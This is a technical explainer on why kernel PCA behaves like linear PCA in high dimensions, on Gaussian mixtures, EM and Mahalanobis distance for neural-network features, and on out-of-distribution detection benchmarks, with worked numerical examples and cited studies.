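Kernel PCA improves on ordinary PCA mainly when the data vary in few directions and the sample is large. In thousands of noisy dimensions, an RBF kernel with a sensible bandwidth gives almost the same components as ordinary PCA, and one with a very small bandwidth gives no useful components. The sensible bandwidth can still be useful, because ordinary PCA can separate classes that individual distances can't.

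### How the kernel becomes linear

With 2,048 points from each of the two classes in 4,096 dimensions, whose centres are 4 units apart, the median squared distance is about 8,192. The median heuristic therefore gives 2σ² = 8,192 and a typical kernel value of e⁻¹, or 0.368. Squared distances have a standard deviation of 2% of their mean, so the kernel values also vary by about 2%. On average they are 0.3679 within a class and 0.3672 between classes.

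Over such a narrow range, the curve of the RBF kernel is practically straight. Writing t for the squared distance, we can replace the curve by its tangent at t = 8,192:

exp(−t/8,192) ≈ e⁻¹ · (2 − t/8,192).

The squared distance t is ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y. Centring the Gram matrix removes the constant term, as well as ‖x‖² and ‖y‖², because each is the same along a row or column. This leaves a constant multiple of the centred inner-product matrix that ordinary PCA uses.

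The tangent gives 0.736 at distance zero, where the true kernel value is 1, so the diagonal needs a correction. Adding 0.264 to every diagonal entry raises all the eigenvalues by the same amount, except the one that centring sets to zero, and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

El Karoui (2010), in *The Spectrum of Kernel Random Matrices*, proved that smooth kernels behave this way in general. The theorem applies when the dimension d and the number of points n grow in proportion. It assumes that each vector is a linear mixture of independent coordinates, that the variance stays bounded in every direction, and that the kernel is a smooth function of squared distance divided by d.

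1. All the squared distances, divided by d, approach a single value τ.
2. A Taylor expansion around τ therefore approximates every off-diagonal entry. It starts with a constant, followed by a linear term made up of vector lengths and inner products.
3. The second-order terms are tiny, but there are about n² of them and they could add up. They turn out to contribute only a constant and some terms that depend on vector lengths. The third-order terms vanish.
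4. The diagonal differs from the expansion by a fixed amount, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix.

The approximation is accurate enough to preserve each eigenvalue and the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are well separated from the rest. El Karoui concludes that kernel PCA may in effect be performing linear PCA in this setting, "despite appearances to the contrary".

Suppose we change the example slightly so that there are four clusters, centred at (±2, ±2) in the first two coordinates, and a point's class depends on whether the two signs agree. In two dimensions, an RBF kernel can produce a component that resembles the product x₁x₂, which separates the classes. With 4,096 dimensions and 4,096 points, that product contributes an eigenvalue of only about 0.002, while the noise eigenvalues range from about 0.26 to 1.7. Kernel PCA still finds the plane that contains the four clusters,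 as ordinary PCA does, but not the curved boundary within it. We could find the boundary by applying a second, nonlinear method to the top two components.

The same limit applies to prediction. In *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions*, Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues (2022) extended El Karoui's theorem to a wider class of kernels and proved that kernel regression in high dimensions predicts no better than a suitably penalised linear model. This holds even when a highly nonlinear kernel model generated the data, because no method can then beat a linear model with so few samples. They conclude that data spread across every direction are too simple a model to explain why nonlinear methods succeed in practice.

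### Recovering the classes anyway

The leading component separates the two classes far better than single distances do because it combines about 8.4 million pairs. Each pair gives weak evidence of the class structure, since kernel values are slightly higher within classes than between them. The eigenvalue from this structure grows in proportion to n, while the spread of the noise eigenvalues grows in proportion to √n.

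A standard formula from random matrix theory gives the accuracy of the leading linear component. Let γ = d/n, and let ℓ be the square of half the distance between the centres, here 2² = 4. If ℓ² is greater than γ, the squared cosine between the leading component and the true class direction approaches

(1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ).

Otherwise it approaches zero. With 4,096 points, γ = 1 and the result is (15/16)/(5/4) = 0.75. The table also gives the error rate if we project new points onto this component and split them halfway:

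| Total points, unlabelled | Squared cosine | Error on new points |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 50% |
| 512 | 0.17 | 21% |
| 1,024 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 4,096 | 0.75 | 4.2% |
| 16,384 | 0.93 | 2.7% |
| True direction known | 1 | 2.3% |

Labels matter most when data are scarce. With 200 labelled points, using the line through the two estimated centres gives an error of about 21%, but with 200 unlabelled points, the leading component is not reliably related to the classes. With 2,000 points, the error is about 5% with labels and 6% without.

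*Kernel Spectral Clustering of Large Dimensional Data* (Couillet and Benaych-Georges, 2015) analyses mixtures of Gaussian classes, which El Karoui's theorem doesn't cover. It studies the normalised Laplacian, a close relative of the Gram matrix in which each kernel value is divided by the square roots of its row and column totals. Here too there is a threshold. Once the classes are different enough, some eigenvalues separate from the rest, and their eigenvectors carry information about the classes, even though all the distances converge to one value.

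Only the kernel's value, slope and curvature at the typical distance affect the result, so two smooth kernels that agree on those three numbers will cluster equally well in the limit. These numbers determine whether the method responds more to differences in the classes' means or in their spread. When the classes differ in spread, two points from the same class can be farther apart on average than two points from different classes. Suppose the coordinates of one class in our example have variance 1.01 instead of 1. Two points from that class then have an average squared distance of 8,274, compared with 8,249 for one point from each class. Couillet and Benaych-Georges point out that similarity need not fall with distance in such cases, and that a kernel which sometimes rises with distance can work better.

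They also tested the theory on 784-pixel images of handwritten zeros, ones and twos, with 64 images of each. The leading eigenvectors of an RBF kernel clearly separated the three digits, apart from a few images. The predicted averages and spreads also appeared to match the observed ones well, although pixel values are far from Gaussian. This is encouraging, but the comparison was visual and used a small sample of digits that are easy to tell apart.

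### Do the assumptions hold for real features?

The features of trained networks depart from El Karoui's assumptions. Estimates of their intrinsic dimension are often between about 15 and 60, so a sample of 10,000 inputs can contain hundreds of inputs per effective dimension. Real features also form clusters, which may be much further apart than the two classes in the example. In some language models, two directions hold 98% of the variance at certain layers, which fits poorly with the assumption that variance is bounded in every direction.

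A model that may be closer to real features appears in a companion paper. El Karoui (2010), in *On Information Plus Noise Kernel Random Matrices*, treats each vector as a low-dimensional signal plus high-dimensional noise, where the total length of the noise is comparable to that of the signal. If Yᵢ is the signal in point i, and ν is the average squared length of the noise, then

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ≈ ‖Yᵢ − Yⱼ‖² + 2ν.

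For an RBF kernel, adding 2ν to every squared distance multiplies every off-diagonal entry of the kernel matrix by exp(−ν/σ²). This leaves their relative sizes unchanged, so the well-separated components converge to those of the signal alone. Kernel PCA can still find curves in this setting.

Kernel PCA with σ = 27.8 separated the two concentric spheres with radii of 40 and 100. Adding noise with an average squared length of 1,000, spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, shrinks the kernel values between different points to about 27% of what they were but preserves their pattern. The two-class example is much harder because the noise has a squared length of about 4,096, while each centre is only 2 units from the midpoint, a squared distance of 4.

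The result depends on every point having about the same amount of noise. El Karoui shows that if the noise in point i is Rᵢ times the usual length, the squared distance between points i and j grows by ν(Rᵢ² + Rⱼ²) instead of 2ν. An RBF kernel then shrinks each noisy point towards zero in feature space by its own factor, so a component may separate noisy inputs from clean ones regardless of their content. This could easily happen with network features, whose lengths vary.

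A few dominant directions cause a different problem. In the earlier example with one large coordinate, the kernel values vary widely, so the tangent approximation fails and kernel PCA is nonlinear. But the first several components are all functions of the large coordinate. One rises along it, the next is U-shaped, and later ones have more bends. Kernel PCA therefore describes a single neuron in great detail and misses the others.

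El Karoui suggests plotting the squared lengths of the vectors and the inner products between them, both divided by d, to check whether the linear theory is relevant to a dataset. The vectors should be centred first. If the lengths don't cluster tightly around one value, or the inner products around zero, the theory probably won't help. In limited simulations, the theory was accurate with only several tens of dimensions when there were about five points per dimension, so it may still apply to small samples of network features, such as 200 points with 40 effective dimensions.

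It is also worth running ordinary PCA alongside kernel PCA. If the leading components are nearly the same, the kernel has added only cost.

### Choosing a bandwidth and the components

The theory gives approximate eigenvalues for the two-class data at different bandwidths:

| 2σ² | Typical kernel value | Eigenvalue of class component | Largest noise eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻³⁶ | 1.000 | 1.000 |
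| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 1.012 | 1.010 |
| 8,192 | 0.37 | 2.56 | 1.74 |
| 81,920 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

At 2σ² = 100, the Gram matrix equals the identity to the 16 digits computers normally keep. All n − 1 components then have the same variance, so kernel PCA cannot reduce the dimension. El Karoui proves that this happens in general when the bandwidth stays fixed as the dimension grows. Large bandwidths are safer because they only bring kernel PCA closer to ordinary PCA.

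Between these extremes, a smaller bandwidth gives more weight to vector length, because short vectors are closer to all the others. Once 2σ² falls below roughly 800, the leading component tracks length, which is pure noise in this example, instead of class. Couillet and Benaych-Georges found a similar problem in their setting. An eigenvector can be pure noise even when its eigenvalue is isolated or the largest, and useful eigenvectors can have eigenvalues that are not extreme.

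Kernel PCA ranks components by variance, without labels, so the ranking doesn't show which components separate the classes. The usual rule of keeping enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance doesn't help much. At 2σ² = 8,192, the class component holds only 0.1% of the variance in feature space, and the eigenvalues fall so slowly that reaching 50% takes about 1,100 components, nearly all of them noise. It is better to look for a gap after the first few eigenvalues, or to use a small labelled set to check which components matter.

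Components are also hard to interpret, because a point in feature space may have no *pre-image*, which is an input that maps to it. With an RBF kernel, there usually isn't one. Every input maps to a vector of length 1, but the midpoint between the images of two different inputs has squared length (1 + k(x, y))/2, which is less than 1. In practice, we search for the input whose image is closest to the point, and the result can depend on where the search starts.

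### Random Fourier features and the Nyström method

The Gram matrix has n² entries, and finding all its eigenvectors takes time proportional to n³. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* with ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images. A full Gram matrix for these images would take up about 13 terabytes at 8 bytes per entry. The paper describes two standard ways to avoid building the matrix.

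**Random Fourier features** approximate the map Φ with a moderate number of random waves. The method works because the RBF kernel k(x, y) equals the mean of cos(ω·(x − y)) when ω is a Gaussian vector whose coordinates have standard deviation 1/σ.

1. Draw M random vectors ω₁, …, ω_M from that Gaussian, and M random shifts u₁, …, u_M between 0 and 2π.
2. Replace each input x by M new numbers, √(2/M) · cos(ωᵢ·x + uᵢ).
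3. Run ordinary PCA on the new table, which has n rows and M columns.

The inner product of two new rows is approximately k(x, y), because the random shifts cancel on average. Computation time now grows as nM² + M³ instead of n³. With M = 4,096, the new table for ImageNet would take about 42 gigabytes. We would not need to hold it all in memory at once, because PCA uses only its 4,096-by-4,096 covariance matrix, which we can build up in batches.

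The approximation is random, however, and its error shrinks only as 1/√M. For a kernel value near 0.37 and M = 4,096, the standard error is about 0.015. In the two-class example, this is larger than both the variation in kernel values (0.008) and the difference between the classes (0.0007), though it would be harmless if kernel values ranged from 0 to 1. Combining many pairs may still recover some of the class pattern, but ordinary PCA on the original 4,096 coordinates would do so without this extra error.

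**The Nyström method** uses a sample of the data in place of random waves.

1. Choose m of the n points as landmarks.
2. Compute the m-by-m matrix A of kernel values between landmarks, and the n-by-m matrix B of kernel values between all points and the landmarks.
3. Approximate the full Gram matrix by B A⁻¹ Bᵀ (using a pseudo-inverse if A has no inverse).
4. Find the components from B A^(−1/2), which gives every point m coordinates, so the full matrix is never needed.

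With the points 0, 1 and 10, σ = 1 again, and 0 and 10 as landmarks, the method reproduces every kernel value between different points, including 0.607 for the pair 0 and 1. But it gives the point 1 a kernel value of 0.368 with itself instead of 1, because it keeps only the part of that point's image that lies in the span of the landmarks' images. For a point far from every landmark, this value would be close to 0.

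The Nyström method works well when a few components account for most of the variance, because a few landmarks can represent all the points. In the two-class example the eigenvalues fall slowly, so the method needs many landmarks to reproduce the kernel matrix. El Karoui warns that the method can be unreliable in high dimensions when used to estimate a kernel's underlying components from a sample. The method is more promising for network features with low intrinsic dimension, since landmarks can cover the regions where the data lie.

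### Reducing the dimension first

Another option is to reduce the number of dimensions before applying a kernel. Khan and Andrews (2026) do this in *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes* to distinguish human writing from machine writing. Part of their system represents each document's style as a vector of 512 numbers and classifies it with a Gaussian process, which predicts a label from kernel values between the new document and labelled ones. They argue that distances concentrate in 512 dimensions, so the kernel can't tell documents apart and the predictions revert to their default.

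Their solution replaces the 512 numbers with four distances. Two are the Euclidean distances to the average human and average machine vectors, and the other two are the same distances after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation within the class. These distances keep the information a linear classifier would use, because the difference between the squared Euclidean distances to two averages depends only on a point's position along the line through them. In the main experiments, the system had 32 labelled documents of each kind. For two Gaussian classes whose centres are 4 units apart in 512 dimensions, classifying points by their position along a line estimated from that many examples would give an error rate of about 12%.

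On the RAID benchmark, the style features alone scored 0.685 on a measure of detection with at most 1% false alarms, where chance is about 0.5. Combining them with two other sets of features raised the score to 0.884. But Khan and Andrews don't report testing the kernel on the original 512 numbers, so we don't know how much reducing them helped.

Their explanation is also only partly right in theory. Predictions do fall back to the default if the bandwidth is so small that the Gram matrix becomes the identity. But if the bandwidth matches the typical distance, the results of Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues suggest that the kernel acts as a linear classifier, which can still be useful. Khan and Andrews fit the kernel's parameters during training, so they might have found a workable bandwidth for a kernel on all 512 numbers. Using labels to reduce the dimension is still sensible with so few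 documents, because kernel PCA would have to find the relevant direction without labels.

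## How does a Gaussian mixture replace a distance with a density?

A kernel scores pairs of points, whereas a Gaussian mixture fits a probability density to the whole dataset and scores each point by the density there. The density is high where data are common and low where they are rare, and it can account for data that spread widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. But estimating those spreads takes a lot of data when a layer has thousands of neurons.

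### One Gaussian

In d dimensions, a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ has the density

N(x | μ, Σ) = (2π)^(−d/2) · |Σ|^(−1/2) · exp(−M²/2),  where M² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

and |Σ| is the determinant of Σ, the product of the variances along its principal directions. Taking logarithms gives

log N = −½M² − ½ log|Σ| − (d/2) log 2π.

M is the *Mahalanobis distance* from x to the mean, which equals the Euclidean distance after whitening. Only the first term depends on x, so under a single Gaussian, a smaller Mahalanobis distance means a higher density. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, write M² as a sum of lᵢ²/λᵢ, where lᵢ is the displacement along the i-th principal direction and λᵢ is the variance along it.

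The four feature vectors used earlier to explain PCA have mean (5, 4), variance 4 along the diagonal and variance 1 across it. The points (8, 7) and (8, 1) are both 4.24 units from the mean. The first lies along the diagonal, so its M² is 18/4 = 4.5, while the second lies across it and has an M² of 18/1 = 18. The density at the first point is therefore e^6.75, or about 850, times the density at the second.

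With more than one Gaussian, the determinant of the covariance matters too. For example, suppose two one-dimensional Gaussians have mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. The point x = 1 has a smaller Mahalanobis distance to the wide Gaussian (0.5 against 1), but the narrow one has the higher density there (0.24 against 0.18) because its probability is less spread out.

Densities can therefore separate classes that have the same mean. *Classifying Overlapping Gaussian Mixtures in High Dimensions* (Cohen, Oz and Levi, 2024) studies this case and shows that even small differences in variance add up over many dimensions. For example, if every coordinate has variance 1 in one class and 1.1 in the other, choosing the class with the higher density gives an error rate of under 2% in 4,096 dimensions, whereas the distances to the two class means are equal and so give no information about the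 class.

### Mixtures and expectation-maximisation

A Gaussian mixture model adds up K Gaussians, called components:

p(x) = π₁N(x | μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(x | μ_K, Σ_K).

The weights π₁, …, π_K are positive and sum to 1. The *responsibility* of component k for a point x is the probability that x came from that component:

r_k(x) = π_k N(x | μ_k, Σ_k) / p(x).

No formula gives the best parameters directly, because we don't know which component produced each point. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM), which Dempster and colleagues described in 1977, alternates between estimating the responsibilities and estimating the components:

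1. Choose starting values for the weights, means and covariances.
2. **E-step.** Compute every component's responsibility for every point.
3. **M-step.** Set each component's mean and covariance to averages over all the points, weighted by its responsibilities. Set its weight to its average responsibility.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood, which is the sum of log p(x) over the data, almost stops rising.

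Take the points 0, 2, 5 and 7, and start with two components of equal weight, with means 1 and 5 and variance 4. The first E-step gives these responsibilities:

| Point | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The new mean of component 1 is (0.95×0 + 0.73×2 + 0.12×5 + 0.02×7) / 1.82, or about 1.2. The full M-step moves the means to 1.2 and 5.4, the variances to 2.3 and 3.3, and the weights to 0.46 and 0.54. The log-likelihood rises from −9.46 to −9.11. Further rounds bring the means close to 1 and 6 and both variances close to 1, and raise the log-likelihood to −8.45.

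EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can settle on a poor solution, so people usually run it from several starting points. It can also break down when a component centres on a single point and its variance shrinks towards zero, because the likelihood then grows without limit. Software usually prevents this by setting a minimum variance.

A component can have a high responsibility for a point even where the density is very low. After fitting, component 2 has a responsibility of practically 1 for the point 100, because component 1 is even further away. The density at 100 is effectively zero, which correctly shows that neither component explains the point.

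### How many components?

More components always fit the data at least as well, so we need a penalty for complexity. Two common criteria are

AIC = 2m − 2 log L  and  BIC = m log n − 2 log L,

where m is the number of free parameters, n the number of points and L the likelihood of the fitted model. The best K is the one with the lowest score. BIC penalises each parameter more heavily than AIC does once n reaches 8.

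In the example, a single Gaussian has two parameters and a log-likelihood of −9.64, while the two-component mixture has five parameters and −8.45. BIC, where lower is better, is 22.1 for one component and 23.8 for two, and AIC is also lower for one. Four points are too few to justify a second component. If 40 points gave the same average log-likelihoods, BIC would be 200 for one component and 187 for two.

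*From Data to Program* (2026) uses BIC in a typical way, fitting mixtures of 1 to 10 components with five random starts for each number of components and keeping the model with the lowest score. The number of components BIC selects may differ from the number of natural groups, because a single curved or long-tailed group may need several Gaussians.

The BIC penalty is very large for wide layers. In 2,048 dimensions, each extra component with a full covariance adds about 2.1 million parameters. With 100,000 inputs, adding a component improves BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by an average of at least 121 per input.

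If the data have class labels, we can use one component per class and skip EM. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes the usual version, which computes each class's mean feature vector and estimates one covariance matrix shared by all classes. A new input's score is its smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to any class mean.

One Gaussian per class may be too few. In *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers*, Venkataramanan, Benbihi and colleagues (2023) point out that images of one class often form several clusters, for instance because they show objects from different angles. During training, they split the classes that the network often misclassifies into clusters, choosing the number with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). They then train the network to treat each cluster as a separate class.

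Class densities can also reveal labelling mistakes. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) fits a Gaussian to each of two classes of medical images and flags an image if its density is sufficiently higher under the other label than under its own. In one example, fine-tuning a network on the corrected labels reduced its test errors by 33.8%.

### Are network features really Gaussian mixtures?

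With enough components, a mixture can approximate almost any density. The practical question is whether a few components, such as one per class, are enough.

The best-known theoretical support comes from Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020), in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as...* They study images made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a random Gaussian vector into a picture. Their argument has three steps:

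1. Each layer of the GAN, and of the network that then processes the picture, stretches distances by at most a fixed factor.
2. Such layers preserve a property of Gaussian vectors called concentration: any function of the vector that changes at a limited rate stays close to its average. The final feature vectors therefore have this property too.
3. For feature vectors with this property, the eigenvalues and leading eigenvectors of the Gram matrix depend only on the class means and covariances when the number of inputs and the dimension are both large. They therefore match those of a Gaussian mixture with the same means and covariances.

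The theorem requires the stretching factors to stay bounded as the networks grow, and the number of classes to stay limited. Seddik and colleagues used three image networks to test it on 1,500 generated images of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers. The eigenvalues and the two leading eigenvectors closely resembled those of the matching Gaussian mixture. Real photographs gave similar results, although the theorem does not cover them.

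This is good evidence about methods that use only the Gram matrix, such as PCA and spectral clustering, but it doesn't show that the features have a Gaussian density. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates is uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, with mean 0 and variance 1. These vectors satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so their Gram matrix behaves like that of standard Gaussian vectors. But a typical standard Gaussian vector has about 340 coordinates outside that range, where the uniform density is zero. A Gaussian fitted to the uniform data would therefore assign typical density values to vectors that the uniform distribution can't produce.

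Seddik and colleagues conclude that the features behave as Gaussian mixtures for linear classifiers, but Mai and Liao (2024) show in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* that this does not always hold. If the features that distinguish the classes are not Gaussian within each class, a linear classifier's accuracy can depend on more than means and covariances. In the earlier example of two classes whose centres are 4 units apart, Gaussian variation along the line between the centres gives an error rate of 2.3%, while uniform variation with the same variance would give zero because it never reaches the midpoint.

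Direct tests of the density give mixed results. Müller and Hein examined a SwinV2 image network with 1,024 features. Vector lengths varied widely both within and between classes, whereas they would vary little within a class if each class were Gaussian with the shared covariance. The features also had much heavier tails than a Gaussian. The variance of a class in a given direction typically differed from the shared variance by about 50%. For a vision transformer trained with a different recipe, the difference was only about 22%, and the lengths were roughly as expected under the Gaussian model. Dividing each SwinV2 vector by its length reduced the difference to about 35%.

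Chapman and Farvardin (2024), in *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, looked at individual features in three convolutional networks. After the first layer, a Gaussian fitted them poorly, and long-tailed distributions such as the Weibull fitted much better. Pairs of features that seemed unrelated at ordinary values also tended to be extremely large together. These results don't rule out a mixture of Gaussians, because the features were compared with single distributions and a mixture can also have long tails.

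A single Gaussian also fails for language models. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) compares two linear summaries of a layer, its average slope and its best linear approximation, which must agree if the layer's inputs are Gaussian. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.44 on real inputs, compared with 0.98 on artificial inputs with the same mean and covariance.

However, *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) found that a Gaussian described most of the data well in an eight-dimensional feature space, apart from outliers in the tails. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) warns that formal tests in high dimensions can reject a Gaussian because of deviations too mild to matter in practice. Checking whether a mixture works for the task is therefore more useful than a formal test.

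### Mixtures fitted to language models

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted mixtures of about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components to feature vectors from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used *factor analysers*, which are Gaussians with a covariance of the form

Σ_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ.

Here the ten columns of W_k describe directions of variation around the component's mean, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix, shared by all components, that describes the leftover noise. Each mixture was trained on 100 million feature vectors by gradient descent rather than EM. Starting the means at k-means centres gave a better fit than starting them at random.

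Some components covered one word in different contexts, and others covered a theme such as film genres. A broad concept such as emotion spanned several components. Related components tended to be neighbours. In the 8,000-component mixtures, 61% of the components checked shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

Shafran and colleagues then tested whether the mixtures could locate specific information. The test alters the part of a feature vector that supposedly holds, for example, a city's continent, and checks whether the model's answer changes as intended. For this they trained smaller mixtures of 25 to 250 components. The table gives the accuracy in per cent:

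| Information and model | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | One factor analyser | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma | 70.0 | 71.7 | same as mixture | 85.7 |
| Continent, Llama | 74.0 | 70.6 | same as mixture | 81.6 |
| Position of the answer, Gemma | 77.9 | 64.9 | 35.0 | 80.2 |
| Position of the answer, Llama | 74.3 | 65.6 | 34.8 | 70.5 |

For continents, a single factor analyser, which has one Gaussian, did as well as the mixture, so the mixture's advantage over PCA can't come from having several components. For the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, the mixture was essential, but PCA still did better on Llama. A method trained with labels reached about 92% on this task in both models. The mixture's scores may be slightly too high because they come from the best of several settings.

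In another experiment, the researchers steered the model's text towards a theme by moving feature vectors towards a component's mean. On a combined score for relevance and fluency, the mixtures' median was about twice that of sparse autoencoders in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although one Llama layer was an exception. Asking for the theme in the prompt worked better than either method.

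These experiments show that the components are useful, but they don't test how accurate the density is. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that when a feature vector is unlike the training data, the mixture may assign it to the nearest component even if no component fits, just as the point 100 was assigned to component 2.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) avoid the Gaussian assumption in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* by training diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data, on a billion feature vectors. For a small Llama model, the lowest Fréchet distance between generated and real vectors was 0.53. The distance was 1.99 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions and 0.22 between two sets of real vectors.

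However, the Fréchet distance can't show that a diffusion model is better than a mixture, because it compares only means and covariances. Samples from one Gaussian with the correct mean and covariance would score about as well as real data. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which Luo and colleagues added noise to real vectors in the larger Llama model, restored them with the diffusion model and put them back. The language model's prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the autoencoder's reconstructions. But they did not compare their model with a mixture, which has the practical advantage of giving the density by a simple formula.

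### Two million numbers per component

A full covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions has 2,048 × 2,049 / 2 = 2,098,176 free entries. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, fewer than the number of dimensions. A covariance matrix estimated from one class's images therefore has zero variance in some directions, so it has no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

Having more inputs than dimensions is not enough either. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and we estimate the covariance from 4,096 inputs, the estimated variances range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Inverting the matrix gives the underestimated directions far too much weight. New inputs from the same distribution therefore look unusual, with an average M² of about 4,100, compared with 2,048 for the inputs used in the fit. Cohen and colleagues find that the error in comparing two estimated Gaussians shrinks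 only in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many inputs.

One remedy is to share a single covariance among all classes, as Müller and Hein do, which is inaccurate when the classes have different shapes. Another is to use a simpler covariance:

| Covariance | Free entries in 2,048 dimensions | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2,098,176 | Nothing |
| Ten directions plus a diagonal | about 22,500 | Most weaker correlations |
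| Full, after PCA to 100 dimensions | 5,050 | All other directions |
| Diagonal | 2,048 | All correlations |

**Shrinkage** keeps the full matrix but mixes it with a multiple of the identity matrix, which pulls every variance towards the average. Giving the identity a weight of 10% in the example above narrows the range from 0.09–2.9 to 0.18–2.7. But shrinkage overstates the variance in directions where the true variance is tiny. If the average variance is 1 and a direction has variance 0.001, shrinkage raises it to about 0.1, and a deviation in that direction counts for about a hundredth as much.

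**A diagonal covariance** needs the least data, but it would miss the difference between (8, 7) and (8, 1) in the first example. Both coordinates have variance 2.5, so M² would be 7.2 for both points. This may be a serious loss in practice. Cohen and colleagues found that when networks classify real data, their decisions depend more on the directions in which each class varies than on how much it varies.

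**A low-rank covariance** needs less data than a full one, but it treats variation outside its few directions as independent noise, even if that variation has structure. The largest mixtures of Shafran and colleagues had about 3,000 feature vectors per component on average, too few to estimate a full covariance in Llama's 4,096 dimensions but enough to estimate ten directions.

**Reducing the dimension with PCA** also makes the covariance invertible. Venkataramanan and colleagues keep enough components to explain 95% of the variance. However, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that low-variance components, like those discarded here, can reveal unfamiliar inputs even when they don't help classification. Chaudhry and colleagues project the features onto the line between the two class means and onto several random directions,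 which avoids ranking directions by variance. They then average the densities over repeated random draws.

### When most directions are uninformative

Even a perfectly estimated density can fail to reveal that an input is unusual. For data from a Gaussian, M² is a sum of d independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so in 2,048 dimensions it has mean 2,048 and standard deviation 64. Suppose an input is 5 standard deviations from the mean in one direction and ordinary in all the others. Such a deviation occurs by chance about once in 1.7 million draws, but it adds only about 25 to M², less than half of M²'s standard deviation. Euclidean distance failed for the same reason in the earlier two-class example.

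Comparing components avoids this problem if they share a covariance. In directions where their means agree, the components have identical terms, which cancel in the responsibilities but not in the density itself. A mixture with the correct components would therefore separate those two classes with only 2.3% error.

Ren and colleagues found this problem in a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and given images from the similar CIFAR-10. Only about 120 directions distinguished the two sets, and the remaining directions outweighed these in the distance. Their *relative Mahalanobis distance* takes the squared distance under a class's Gaussian and subtracts the squared distance under one Gaussian fitted to all the training data, so directions in which the two Gaussians agree cancel out. This raised the chance of ranking an unfamiliar image as more unusual than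 a familiar one from 75% to 81%.

The subtraction can also remove useful evidence. If an input is unusual in a direction where the classes don't differ, both distances rise by the same amount and their difference doesn't change. Kamoi and Kobayashi found such directions useful. The two findings are compatible if inputs very different from the training data stand out in directions where the classes don't differ, while inputs that closely resemble it stand out mainly in directions that separate the classes.

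## Which method best separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones?

No detector is best on every network. On a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, a detector based on kernel PCA made fewer mistakes than linear PCA or nearest-neighbour distance. On a vision transformer, a corrected Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than kernel PCA. Dividing every feature vector by its length improved all of these methods, often greatly.

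### The task and its two metrics

A classifier with 1,000 categories assigns one of them to any picture, even a picture that fits none of them. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* means distinguishing inputs that are unlike the training data from inputs that resemble it. A detector computes a score for each input, usually from the last layer before the output, and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. Nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like, so the threshold has to be set using familiar data alone.

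Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar test inputs. The *false positive rate at 95% true positives*, or FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts at that threshold. Lower is better, and random scores would give 95%. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so random scores give 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

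Even with a low FPR95, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose 1 input in 100 is unfamiliar and FPR95 is 20%, which would be a good result on the benchmarks below. Out of 10,000 inputs, the detector flags 80 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only 14% of its alarms are correct.

The most common large benchmark uses ImageNet-1K as the familiar data and takes unfamiliar pictures from iNaturalist (nature photographs), SUN and Places (scenes) and Textures, limited to categories that ImageNet lacks. Even on this benchmark, figures from different papers are hard to compare. With the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, got an average FPR95 of 38% from nearest neighbours and 63% from Mahalanobis distance. Fang and colleagues used another version of the same network and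 found the reverse, with 57% from nearest neighbours and 43% from Mahalanobis distance.

### Mahalanobis distance and the length of vectors

In 2018 Lee and colleagues introduced the class-wise Mahalanobis score described in the previous section. They combined the distances from several layers, but most researchers now use only the last layer.

This detector works well on some networks and badly on others that classify equally well. Müller and Hein tested it on NINCO, a set of unfamiliar images that researchers had checked for familiar objects. FPR95 was 31.3% for one vision transformer and 58.2% for SwinV2, although SwinV2 classified more accurately.

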